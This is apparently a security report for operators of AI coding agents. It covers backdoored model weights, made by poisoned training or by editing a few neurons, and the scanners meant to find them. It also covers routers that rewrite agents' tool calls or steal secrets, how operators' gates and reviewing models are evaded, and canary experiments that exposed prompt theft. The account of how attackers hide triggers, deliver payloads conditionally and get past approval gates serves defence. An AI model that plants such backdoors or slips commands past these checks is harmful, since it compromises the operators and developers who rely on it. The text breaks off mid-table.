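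Performance on ordinary tasks doesn't reveal the backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the shop tasks before this training and 35.4% after it, even with 5% of the data poisoned, so a developer would see only an improvement. Boisvert and colleagues found that poisoned agents did about as well as agents trained on clean data. The attack is easy to miss partly because leaking data doesn't interrupt the agent's work. When the researchers instead trained the agent to visit the attacker's website, it did so in 69% of tasks and completed only 5% of them, which would be much easier to notice.

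The second row of the table is closest to the situation of an operator who downloads weights. For that row, the researchers trained the backdoored WebArena model on its original dataset with every malicious example removed, and the backdoor still worked every time. In a separate test, they rewarded an agent poisoned by a data supplier for completing 200 clean tasks. Its completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent was never penalised for leaking. The backdoored weights in the table were an extreme case because poisoned examples made up 25% or 50% of their earlier training data, and a weaker backdoor might fade sooner.

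The third row also needs some caution, because the trigger was the text of the planted instructions. Part of the result is that the agent became easier to hijack with that text. Training still made a large difference, since the same text had worked in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks before training. But a filter is more likely to notice an explicit instruction than a harmless-looking trigger.

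One filter, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web recordings from the third attack with no false alarms. More than 370 would still get through, and 225 were enough to have some effect. None of the four filters caught more than 8% of the recordings poisoned with the data supplier's harmless-looking triggers.

### Editing a few neurons

A repackager can also plant a backdoor in a finished model without poisoned training data. Zeng and colleagues changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work. They chose neurons that contribute almost nothing to normal answers. The edited neurons stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears, and then each pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. Longer commands need more neurons, but a short command can download and run a longer program.

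When the researchers fitted the edit to 23 recordings, the malicious command appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the normal ones. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons worked 51.0% of the time with 23 recordings and 83.7% with 2,393. The attack also depends on the harness, because the model has to produce the command in the harness's tool-call format. An edited model produced the exact action 40% of the time in a harness whose format the researchers had not used for fitting.

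Zeng and colleagues say an AI coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the weakness autonomously. If that's right, planting this kind of backdoor may soon take little expertise.

### Searching the weights

Someone who has the weights can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, trigger and all. The scanner then picks out strings that keep recurring and gives each candidate string x a score:

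score(x) = average over test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD).

A is the amount of attention from the prompt's words to x, H is how varied the model's output becomes, and D is how likely the model's normal answer remains when x is present. The Greek letters are weights. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the rest of the prompt then has little effect and the model gives one fixed kind of answer. Finally, the scanner adds the ten lowest-scoring candidates to test questions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since fragments often activate the backdoor too.

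The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The last step also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds vulnerabilities. An operator worried about data leaks would need a different test.

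The method has more trouble with triggers that depend on meaning instead of fixed words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's main assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Backdoors inserted by editing neurons directly may also defeat the scanner, because there may be no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

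Other detectors examine the weights. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build one to detect their own attack. It flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones, without needing the original model for comparison. That false-alarm rate is a problem if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, scanning all 1,000 would probably find it but would also flag about 97 clean models.

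Watch the Weights, a defence that compares a model with its base version and then monitors it for unusual activity, raised far more false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues found that it caught every attack but flagged 97% of ordinary τ-Bench tasks and 100% of ordinary WebArena tasks. On τ-Bench, the sample it had learned from was mostly general tool-calling examples, so it treated normal airline work as suspicious.

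An attacker who knows how a detector works can often avoid it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads part of a trigger from a model's parameters without running the model. When Khilar adapted the attack to evade this method, the method failed to recover the trigger from any of 16 models. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it runs, may have a similar weakness. They scored above 0.99 at predicting misbehaviour in laboratory sleeper agents, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but Matsuoka worries that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

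A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street suggests how hard it is to find a backdoor without knowing what sort of trigger to expect. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, recounts that the organisers planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and gave entrants the complete weights. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people worked out the full trigger and behaviour of one copy, and no one fully identified the backdoors in the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant made no progress with prompts and activity readings, then solved some of the contest's models by inspecting their weights.

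### Open and closed models compared

An operator can't try any of this with a closed model. Microsoft notes that its scanner needs the model files, so it does not work on a model available only through a developer's service. The operator can test the model's answers but must rely on the developer to check the weights. Far fewer people can tamper with a closed model, since outsiders can't publish an altered copy. However, Zeng and colleagues warn that an employee with permission to change the weights could still plant a backdoor before release.

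Anyone can publish an altered copy of an open-weight model, but anyone can also compare that copy with the original. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison because their backdoor changes a few neurons by a lot, whereas compression and further training make changes throughout the model. An operator can avoid most repackagers by downloading the developer's own release and compressing it in-house. If the developer's release already contains the backdoor, comparing copies will not reveal it, and only the less reliable detectors remain.

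An operator who does this work is probably better placed to find a backdoor than a customer of a closed model. Someone who just downloads the most popular compressed copy may well be worse off. An operator who rents an open-weight model from an outside host loses much of the benefit, because a clean public copy doesn't prove that the host runs that copy.

Since no check is reliable, Zeng and colleagues also advise limiting what the agent can access, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring approval for consequential actions. With these measures, a triggered model in the coding agent would still have to get its command past the harness. It would probably succeed if the harness is in auto-approve mode and the agent can access the programmer's passwords.

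### Public models and the DeepSeek case

Researchers or contest organisers made all the backdoored models described so far. At least one reached the public. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. These experiments show that backdoors are feasible, but they don't measure how common backdoors are in the models people download.

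The best-known suspicion about a public model is about DeepSeek-R1. In November 2025, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reported that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. In one example, it put secret values directly into the code of a payment program and claimed to follow PayPal's best practices. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes a test that ran 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of trigger words five times each, producing 30,250 answers. It reports that terms such as Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong could raise the likelihood of insecure code by 50%.

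This resembles a backdoor, but there is no evidence that anyone planted it. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have taught the model to associate these words with something negative and worsened its code as a side effect. The effect is also much weaker than that of a typical laboratory backdoor, where the trigger makes a behaviour go from almost never occurring to almost always occurring.

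The finding may not be reliable. *gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes an attempt to replicate what appears to be the same result. The attempt found no noticeable difference between two trigger words and a control, but it used only 100 answers per condition, which could easily miss a moderate effect. The people who ran it also said that they had no security background and that the original report left out many details of the method.

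Insecure code harms the operator whether or not the flaws are intentional. An operator whose agent works on projects that mention these subjects can give the model the same coding tasks with and without the sensitive words and compare the number of flaws.

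## Routers that rewrite an agent's commands

Making the model safer protects a coding agent only if the model's commands reach the agent unchanged. A router can replace a command after the model has written it, so the model's safety training can't prevent the change.

Researchers have caught a few routers rewriting agents' commands, mostly free services of unknown ownership. It is unclear how common the attack is among routers run by established companies. In laboratory tests, agents in auto-approve mode ran the altered commands, and the checks an operator can add caught only some of them.

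### Why encryption doesn't help

A router has to decrypt each request to identify the requested model, so encrypting the connections on either side doesn't protect against the router itself. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary interception, where an attacker has to break the encryption, forge a certificate or divert the traffic. A router needs to do none of these because the operator has configured the agent to send its requests there.

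Luo and colleagues write a model's answer as r = (x, c), where x is the explanation and c is the part the harness acts on, mainly the tool calls. On a direct connection, the harness can assume that c came from the provider because no one else could have changed it. A router in between can replace c with a different tool call, c′, and the harness runs c′ as long as the format is valid. The encryption certificate proves only that the message came from the router. The harness could detect the change if providers signed each tool call, but they don't.

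A request may also pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the main field study of routers, repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The reseller gets its access from an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes the request to a host. All of them can read and change the traffic, but only the reseller appears in the developer's settings.

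### What 428 routers did

For that field study, reported in *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through shops hosted on Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities.

The paper defines two main attacks. In payload injection, the router changes a tool call, for example to download an installer from the attacker's server. In secret exfiltration, the router copies passwords and keys from the traffic without changing it, so the agent has nothing to detect.

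Two variants of payload injection are harder to catch. In dependency-targeted injection, the router replaces the name of a software package with the name of one the attacker has published. The command still downloads from the usual package index, so a check on web addresses won't catch it, and the package stays on the machine after the operator stops using the router. In conditional delivery, the router injects the payload only under certain conditions, such as when a request involves a particular tool, keyword or type of user, or after a certain time or number of requests.

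To test each router, the researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage. The agent's tasks included running shell commands, installing packages and handling files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned, while monitoring software checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. Another AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or package, so harmless reformatting didn't count.

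They also planted canaries, which are unique fake secrets whose later use proves that someone read the message containing them. Some were credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Another was the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (of 28) | Free routers (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
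| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| AWS canary used after passing through the router | 0 | 17 |
| Cryptocurrency taken after the key passed through the router | 0 | 1 |

Sources give different totals for the routers that misused secrets. Liu and colleagues give 17, which covers only the AWS credentials. Fu and colleagues cite the same study for a total of 18, presumably by adding the router linked to the cryptocurrency theft. The figure of 26 probably adds the nine routers that injected code to the 17, so it would not be a count of credential theft. Both sums are correct only if no router appears in more than one row of the table.

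The thief may also be someone other than the company that runs the router. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary on the study, points out that any company further along the chain could have taken the secret, and that an automated credential scanner or an intruder could have produced the same result. The same doubt applies to the cryptocurrency theft, in which the researchers lost less than $50. The operator's secret is compromised in any case, but these results don't show that 17 router companies steal credentials.

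The sample also came from the part of the market where trouble was most likely. Many of the free routers use the same two open-source templates. The study left out routers for large companies and invitation-only services, and it did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. The overall injection rate of 9 in 428, or 2.1%, is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among established companies' routers.

The sample of paid routers is too small to show whether they are safer than free ones. Injecting routers made up 3.6% of the sample (1 of 28), but their true share of the paid market could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. No paid router misused a canary, but if paid routers were linked to AWS misuse as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still show no cases about 30% of the time.

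### Honest routers in other hands

A router can expose its customers even if its owner means no harm. In the first of two further experiments on this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people who run routers share access. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether a router company, an unrelated person or someone in a longer chain had reused the key. Still, a user whose router relies on a stolen key may expose their session to the key's owner.

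In the second experiment, the researchers set up weakly secured decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 separate IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people eventually built them into working router chains. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and the researchers saw 99 credentials in it.

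Of those 440 sessions, 401 (91%) were already in auto-approve mode. An attacker who controlled one of the decoys could have changed a command in any of them, and it would have run without a person's approval. The share among all agent users may well be lower, since people who end up on unsecured routers are probably less cautious than average. But the users in these sessions could not have known that a decoy was in the chain.

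The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 shows how attackers can take over an honest router. Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) dates it to 24 March and reports that the stolen credentials included database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines.

Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* and *The Cost of Proxies* attribute the breach to dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's private package and the installer fetches the attacker's version. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, drawing on other reporting, says the attackers used a stolen publishing token for PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They reportedly obtained the token by compromising Trivy, a security scanner.

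The stolen token is the more convincing explanation. Fu and colleagues identify the malicious releases as LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, so the attackers published new versions of the real package. They would have needed LiteLLM's publishing rights, which dependency confusion doesn't provide.

Liu and colleagues treat the incident as a large-scale case of payload injection because the malicious code had access to every request and answer. The documented harm, however, was the theft of secrets. The attackers could have rewritten agents' commands, but there is no evidence that they did.

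### Changing where requests go

An attacker can also obtain secrets by changing where a router sends its requests. A flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-84377, let any logged-in user put their own address in a request. The router would then send the request there, along with the operator's key for the model provider. LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete, and the check did not cover nested parts of the request.

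LiteLLM began publishing fixes on 9 August 2026 and published an advisory on 26 August. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the flaw affects every final release from before 9 August, and versions from 1.97.0 onwards are outside the recorded range of affected versions. An operator who gave accounts to people they didn't fully trust should replace the provider keys as well as update the software, because updating doesn't disable a key that someone has already copied.

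Changing the harness's own endpoint setting has worse consequences, because it puts the attacker in the router's position. Such settings are common. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, Luo and colleagues found 25 interactive agents and similar programs where a custom endpoint would make sense, and 23 of these let users supply their own key or endpoint.

A redirected agent can appear to work normally, because the attacker's server can forward each request to the real provider. It would therefore be sensible to store the endpoint setting where the agent can't edit it and to have the harness refuse unfamiliar addresses. An agent with unrestricted shell access might bypass both measures, so whatever enforces them should run outside the agent's control.

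### Why a clean test proves little

An operator might try to check a router by sending it some test tasks and inspecting the tool calls that come back. Suppose the router alters a share p of sessions at random. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the router alters 1% of sessions, an operator who runs 30 tests has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of seeing no altered sessions. The operator would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of catching one.

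Malicious routers are even harder to detect by testing when they inject code only under certain conditions. One router in the field study injected code only after the first 50 requests, so 30 single-request tests would miss it, and only the last ten of 60 could reveal it. Another injected code only in auto-approve sessions on projects written in Rust or Go, so even thousands of tests on a Python project would not reveal it.

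Liu and colleagues found these two routers because their tests happened to meet the conditions. Other routers in the sample may have had conditions that the tests never met, so the number that inject code may be higher than nine. A router can also change after the tests, for instance when it gets a new owner or supplier.

In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked for code and setup instructions, used an automated screen to pick out suspicious responses, and then read those in context. They confirmed no injections in 3,332 responses, but this is still consistent with the earlier results.

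Wu and colleagues tested routers from a different part of the market, each with an English interface, public prices and card or PayPal payment. Even if 2.1% of such routers injected code, as in the earlier study, a sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. They also sent separate requests without running the returned commands, and they warn that this would miss attacks that depend on longer conversations, credentials or tool use. The large number of responses from these 20 routers is fairly good evidence of how they handle simple requests, but much weaker evidence about routers in general or about agent sessions.

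The researchers did find that four routers returned tool calls in the first round of tests even though the request had explicitly turned tools off. None did so in repeat tests 11 to 18 days later. The calls may have come from a fault in how the routers converted requests, and nothing suggests that they were malicious. But a harness that relies on the router to enforce its restrictions could run a call that the operator had forbidden. The harness can avoid this by checking each call against its own permissions.

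### What agents do with an altered answer

Fu and colleagues used a test system called SIDEL to study what happens on a programmer's machine when a router is dishonest. SIDEL records an agent's normal run on a programming task, including each answer from the model, then replays the run with one answer changed. Because the other recorded answers stay the same, differences in the agent's behaviour are much easier to trace to that change.

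The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, with 100 each for running harmful code, adding bugs, stealing private data and tampering with software dependencies. They used each one on three tasks based on real GitHub issues, making 1,200 runs per configuration. They also varied how the router inserted the call:

- Response substitution replaced the model's whole answer with the malicious call and gave no explanation.
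- Response append kept the original answer and added the malicious call at the end, so the agent also carried out the work that the model had intended.
- Polished injection added the call and rewrote the explanation to account for it.
- Distribution alignment generated a new answer token by token, leaving no visible join between the original and the injected material.

Distribution alignment mixes two sets of probabilities for the next token:

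P(token) = 0.75 × P(token given the task, the original answer and the injection) + 0.25 × P(token given the task alone).

A router needs the model's token probabilities to do this. It would probably have to run the model itself, which is possible with an open-weight model but not with most closed ones. The three simpler methods don't need these probabilities.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode ran every malicious call, whichever method the router used. This is nearly inevitable in auto-approve mode, but more restrictive settings had weaknesses too. Claude Code's plan mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, which have no effect on a call that the router inserted. Some of the agents also had automated review, but the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too.

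Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval. A careful person might have rejected some of these commands, especially one unrelated to the task. In one run, the agent was fixing a rule in a tool that checks database code when the router inserted a command to download and run a remote script. The agent ran it without triggering any review.

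In tests using response substitution, Claude Code ran with four different models and blocked no malicious calls with any of them. The share of tasks completed fell by less than 1 percentage point with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. An operator who checked only whether the agent finished its work could easily miss the attack.

### Passing tests with a hidden flaw

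A router can also leave the commands alone and alter the code the agent writes. In an attack built by Luo and colleagues, the router changes one part of the tool call, then sends the altered draft back to the same model, which rewrites the surrounding text. The explanation therefore matches the new code and sounds like the model's usual writing.

They tested it on real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. In one case, the model wrote a correct fix that made untrusted text harmless before it appeared on a web page. The router changed one line so that the text went through unprocessed, which would let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Claude Code applied the edit, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The result was the same with all five models.

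Across 60 Django runs, the altered code failed a hidden security check 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% without the attack. Luo and colleagues say the public tests still passed in all of the 69.0%, but the code passed those tests only 51.7% of the time, so this can't be right if both figures cover the same runs. In that case, between 20.7% and 51.7% of runs passed the public tests but failed the security check, which is still a serious problem for anyone who treats a passing test as proof of a safe fix.

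The effect was clearer on APPS, a larger set of programming exercises. The attack lowered the share of solutions that passed the public tests only slightly, from 65.4% to 62.4%, and 99.7% of the passing solutions contained the weakened behaviour. Public tests check whether code works and rarely cover deliberate security flaws. An operator worried about this should run separate security tests on the agent's changes.

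The attack also works outside programming. On ASB, a benchmark with agents in ten jobs, it succeeded in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. Luo and colleagues say that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection has to persuade the model and the router doesn't. The attack still succeeded less often with Claude Opus 4.6 (61.9%) than with the other four models (at least 94% each). Perhaps Opus 4.6 was more likely to object when it saw the results of the altered call on its next turn.

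### What the operator's own checks catch

Liu and colleagues tested defences that an operator can add without help from the router or provider. The strongest was a gate that blocks a command if it downloads from an unapproved web address or installs an unapproved package. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the gate stopped all 500 altered commands and all 500 package swaps, and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless commands. A gate that checked only web addresses would have missed the package swaps.

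In a second test, the attacker knew about the gate and got past it every time. The attacker either hosted the malicious file at an approved address or placed a script on the machine beforehand and ran it with a harmless-looking command. The gate is still worth using because the routers in the field study may not be designed to beat it, but it offers little protection against an attacker who has studied it.

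Fu and colleagues got much weaker results from a similar list of approved addresses and packages. They also tested having a second language model review each call before the harness ran it. The table shows the share of malicious calls each defence stopped, with the range across four reviewing models.

| How the router changed the answer | Approved list | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the whole answer | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% |
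| Added a call at the end | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% |
| Added a call and rewrote the explanation | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% |
| Generated a new answer | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% |

The two studies' results probably differ mostly because they tested different attacks. The commands in Liu and colleagues' test downloaded files or installed packages, which is what the gate looks for. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' malicious calls introduced bugs, and 123 of the 400 created or edited files. A file edit may contain no web address or package name for the gate to check. Calls to edit existing files also never triggered the reviewing models.

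Fu and colleagues also connected the reviewing models directly to their providers, so the router couldn't change their verdicts. The cheap reviewer in the coding-agent example lacks this protection. An operator who wants a second model to check commands should connect it directly too. Even with this protection, around half of the malicious calls got through in most configurations.

It is harder to say how much these defences would interfere with normal work. Fu and colleagues report the share of blocked calls that were harmless, which was 30% to 44% for the approved list and 9% to 53% for the reviewing models. This is not a false-alarm rate, which would be the share of harmless calls that the defence blocked. But it shows that a reviewer can be a nuisance. With Kimi-2.7 Code as the reviewer, more than half the blocked calls were harmless in two of the four tests.

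Liu and colleagues also tried scoring each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell commands or unusually random text. This caught 89.0% of plain altered commands but only about half of the package swaps and conditional attacks, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. At that rate, a session with 200 harmless calls would produce about 13 false alarms. When they lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, the method caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the package swaps.

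Detectors did even worse on the subtle code changes that Luo and colleagues made. With false alarms limited to 5%, the best detector, which looked for text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes. A detector for prompt injection caught 2% and 9%, respectively, and fixed policy rules caught none. These tools had little to detect because the altered code was valid and looked ordinary.

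The changes left some traces. Luo and colleagues used a statistical test that compares many answers with genuine ones from the same model, and it detected a difference in 54.2% of the attacked runs, far above the 5% expected by chance. Their claim that altered answers are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones is therefore too strong. But the test needs many answers, so it can't be used to check a single command before it runs. Rewriting the explanation also roughly doubles the tokens used on that turn, which an operator with their own provider account might notice by comparing the provider's usage record with the agent's log.

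The operator has to store such a log where the router can't change it. Liu and colleagues' version records the request, the response and the router's address in about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It helps the operator work out which sessions and secrets were exposed after an attack, but doesn't prevent one.

The defence can also fail without any action by an attacker. Claude Code lets operators run a script, called a hook, before each tool call, and this script can serve as the gate. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that if the script crashes or times out, the call continues through the normal permission process. In auto-approve mode, the call then runs. A mistyped path to the script can disable the gate without warning, so the operator should check that the gate blocks a forbidden test command.

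These defences all check the router's responses. They can't stop a router from copying secrets out of a request on its way to the model, and a provider's signature on the answer wouldn't either. The operator can only limit the loss, by keeping secrets out of the session where possible, giving the agent credentials with narrow permissions, and replacing any credentials that have passed through a router they no longer trust.

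## The Dragos experiment with secrets planted in two million prompts

Canaries, which are secrets planted in prompts, can reveal a theft that leaves no trace in the model's answer. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, planted them in about two million prompts from July to November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that they revealed three breached providers, theft of prompts and cases where no-retention settings were ignored.

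The experiment is strong evidence that outsiders read some of the prompts that customers send to AI companies. It is weaker evidence about which company was at fault in each case, and it can't show how common the problem is.

### How the canaries worked

Each request carried a web address, a fake login and an AWS key, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, also mentions unique server names and links to private code repositories. The AWS keys were real, so a thief could try one, but the account they belonged to was empty.

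Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. If Dragos kept its own list of secrets safe, anyone who used a secret must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the request that contained it.

Researchers also use canary keys outside AI. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes leaving them in files on decoy servers. An alert goes off when a thief tries a key at AWS, and the server's records show the internet address of whoever took the file. Moore had no such records for a prompt, because the copying happened on another company's machines. He could see who used a secret and which request it came from, but he had to infer where it was stolen.

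### Narrowing down where a leak lies

To do this, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to someone using the secrets. Suppose resellers A and B both forward requests to the same host, and the researcher plants different canaries in the requests sent through each.

| Canaries that someone uses | Likely source of the leak | Other possible explanation |
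|---|---|---|
| Only those sent through A | Reseller A | A passes requests through another company that B doesn't use |
| Those sent through A and those sent through B | The host | Both resellers leak, or both use the same hidden relay |
| None | Unknown | Someone copies the prompts but never uses the secrets |

The comparison works only if the researcher knows which companies handled each request. Under30CEO reports that Moore's team mapped about 2,000 routes by studying nested error messages and image downloads. An error message can contain text from several of the systems that passed it back. If a request includes a link to an image, some machine on the route has to download it, which reveals the machine's address. Hundreds of the routes included a system the team could not identify, so even a careful comparison may blame a known company for a leak at an unknown one.

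### Stolen keys at three or more hosts

The most serious findings were signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosts. In the worst case, they stole about 200 AWS keys. Under30CEO dates this theft to the second half of October. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that attackers tried some of the keys within hours, then used them in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

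According to UA.News, the attackers checked whether the keys gave access to stored files and to the AWS services that hold passwords and configuration settings. They also tried to switch on AI models in the account, and Under30CEO reports that they tried to give themselves lasting access. By November their tools included ARTEX, an AI-driven program for testing and breaking into computer systems, which Cybernews links to several recent attacks.

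The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran, yet attackers still obtained the secrets in them. Moore concluded from this that someone was copying data where requests entered the provider's infrastructure. That makes the model, or anything that handles its answers, an unlikely source. It doesn't rule out a dishonest employee, though the attackers' behaviour looks more like an ordinary break-in. According to Under30CEO, none of the three hosts knew about the problem until Dragos told them.

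Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July and reports that people were still using planted keys and links in November. A thief can keep using a key long after losing access to the host, so these dates don't mean that any single breach lasted four months.

Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the hosts processed them alongside the test prompts. That seems right, because an attacker copying traffic would have had no obvious way to pick out only Moore's prompts. The number of customers affected is unknown.

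A customer's risk depended on which host they used and when. Moore spread the prompts over many services and five months, and an attacker could steal only those that passed through a system while it was compromised. Dividing the 200 stolen keys by two million prompts gives 0.01%, but the risk must have been far higher for a customer of that host in late October, and a customer of a secure host faced none of it.

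### Resellers who could read prompts

In the second group of findings, several resellers on a marketplace for AI models could view and keep customers' prompts through standard logging. According to Cybernews, they didn't need to exploit a flaw or bypass the platform's controls.

UA.News reports a more serious conclusion, that some resellers passed the logged data to people who later used the test credentials. This conclusion is based on Moore's comparison of routes, which is good evidence that the leak depended on the reseller. But an intruder could have produced the same pattern by breaking into the reseller's logs, just as an intruder could explain the stolen AWS canaries in the study of 428 routers.

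Router operators can have ordinary reasons for logging, such as finding faults, and some disclose it. According to *Router*, an entry in Slack's app directory, the company Ramp's router records model inputs, outputs and tool calls by default and keeps them for a year. Customers can turn this off, but doing so doesn't delete existing recordings. Nothing suggests that Ramp has misused any data. Still, an intruder who broke into an archive like this could read up to a year of an agent's sessions, rather than only those intercepted live during the break-in.

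### Links opened despite no-retention settings

Many AI companies offer a setting called Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) defines as a promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing the request. Without ZDR, data may remain in temporary logs, caches and records kept for debugging or detecting abuse, according to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*. ZDR differs from a promise not to train on customers' data, because a company can keep a prompt for months without training on it.

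The terms also vary between developers. OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible customers, while Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for some models so that it can monitor their safety. An operator who switches to another developer's model may therefore lose a protection.

Moore found that from July to October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests he sent to the laboratory's models. Among requests marked as ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds, so these settings didn't stop the visits. The higher share doesn't show that the settings caused more visits, since the marked requests may have gone by different routes or at different times.

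Some US hosts resold the laboratory's models, and requests sent through them led to the same kind of visits. An operator who wants prompts to a Chinese open-weight model to stay with a US host needs to know whether that host runs the model on its own machines.

A safety filter could open a link while processing a request and keep nothing, so an opened link doesn't always prove that someone stored the prompt. The two-thirds figure measures how often the laboratory's systems acted on the content of supposedly protected prompts. The share of prompts that anyone kept could be lower.

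Late visits are much better evidence of storage. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone opened from China 24 days after Moore sent it, and that several devices opened later. Cybernews reports visits months after a single request, and one link that turned up in a company's internal chat in China. In these cases someone had kept at least the link, but not necessarily the company that promised ZDR. The host could have forwarded the request to a company that had made no such promise.

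ZDR also offers little protection against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive, even if the host honours it. Network Security Magazine reports that the exposed prompts included some marked for ZDR.

### What OpenRouter and the hosts said

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, announced that the router had removed three hosts and taken 125 endpoints (each one host's version of one model) off its list of ZDR services. Some removals were precautionary, so 125 isn't a count of proven violations. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all customers who might be affected.

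The company is adapting Moore's method for continuous use and checking network routes to find hosts that forward requests to others. Before it puts an endpoint back on the ZDR list, it will require assurances and validation from the host. These checks should make it harder for a host to ignore its own policy, though the canary tests will miss the same things as Moore's.

OpenRouter had not named the three removed hosts by 1 December. Its post links to notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita without saying that these are the hosts it removed, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as such. They may not be the three breached hosts in Moore's report, because Novita describes a routing mistake and no break-in. ENTER.CO summarises the companies' explanations as follows.

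| Company | What it said happened | Period |
|---|---|---|
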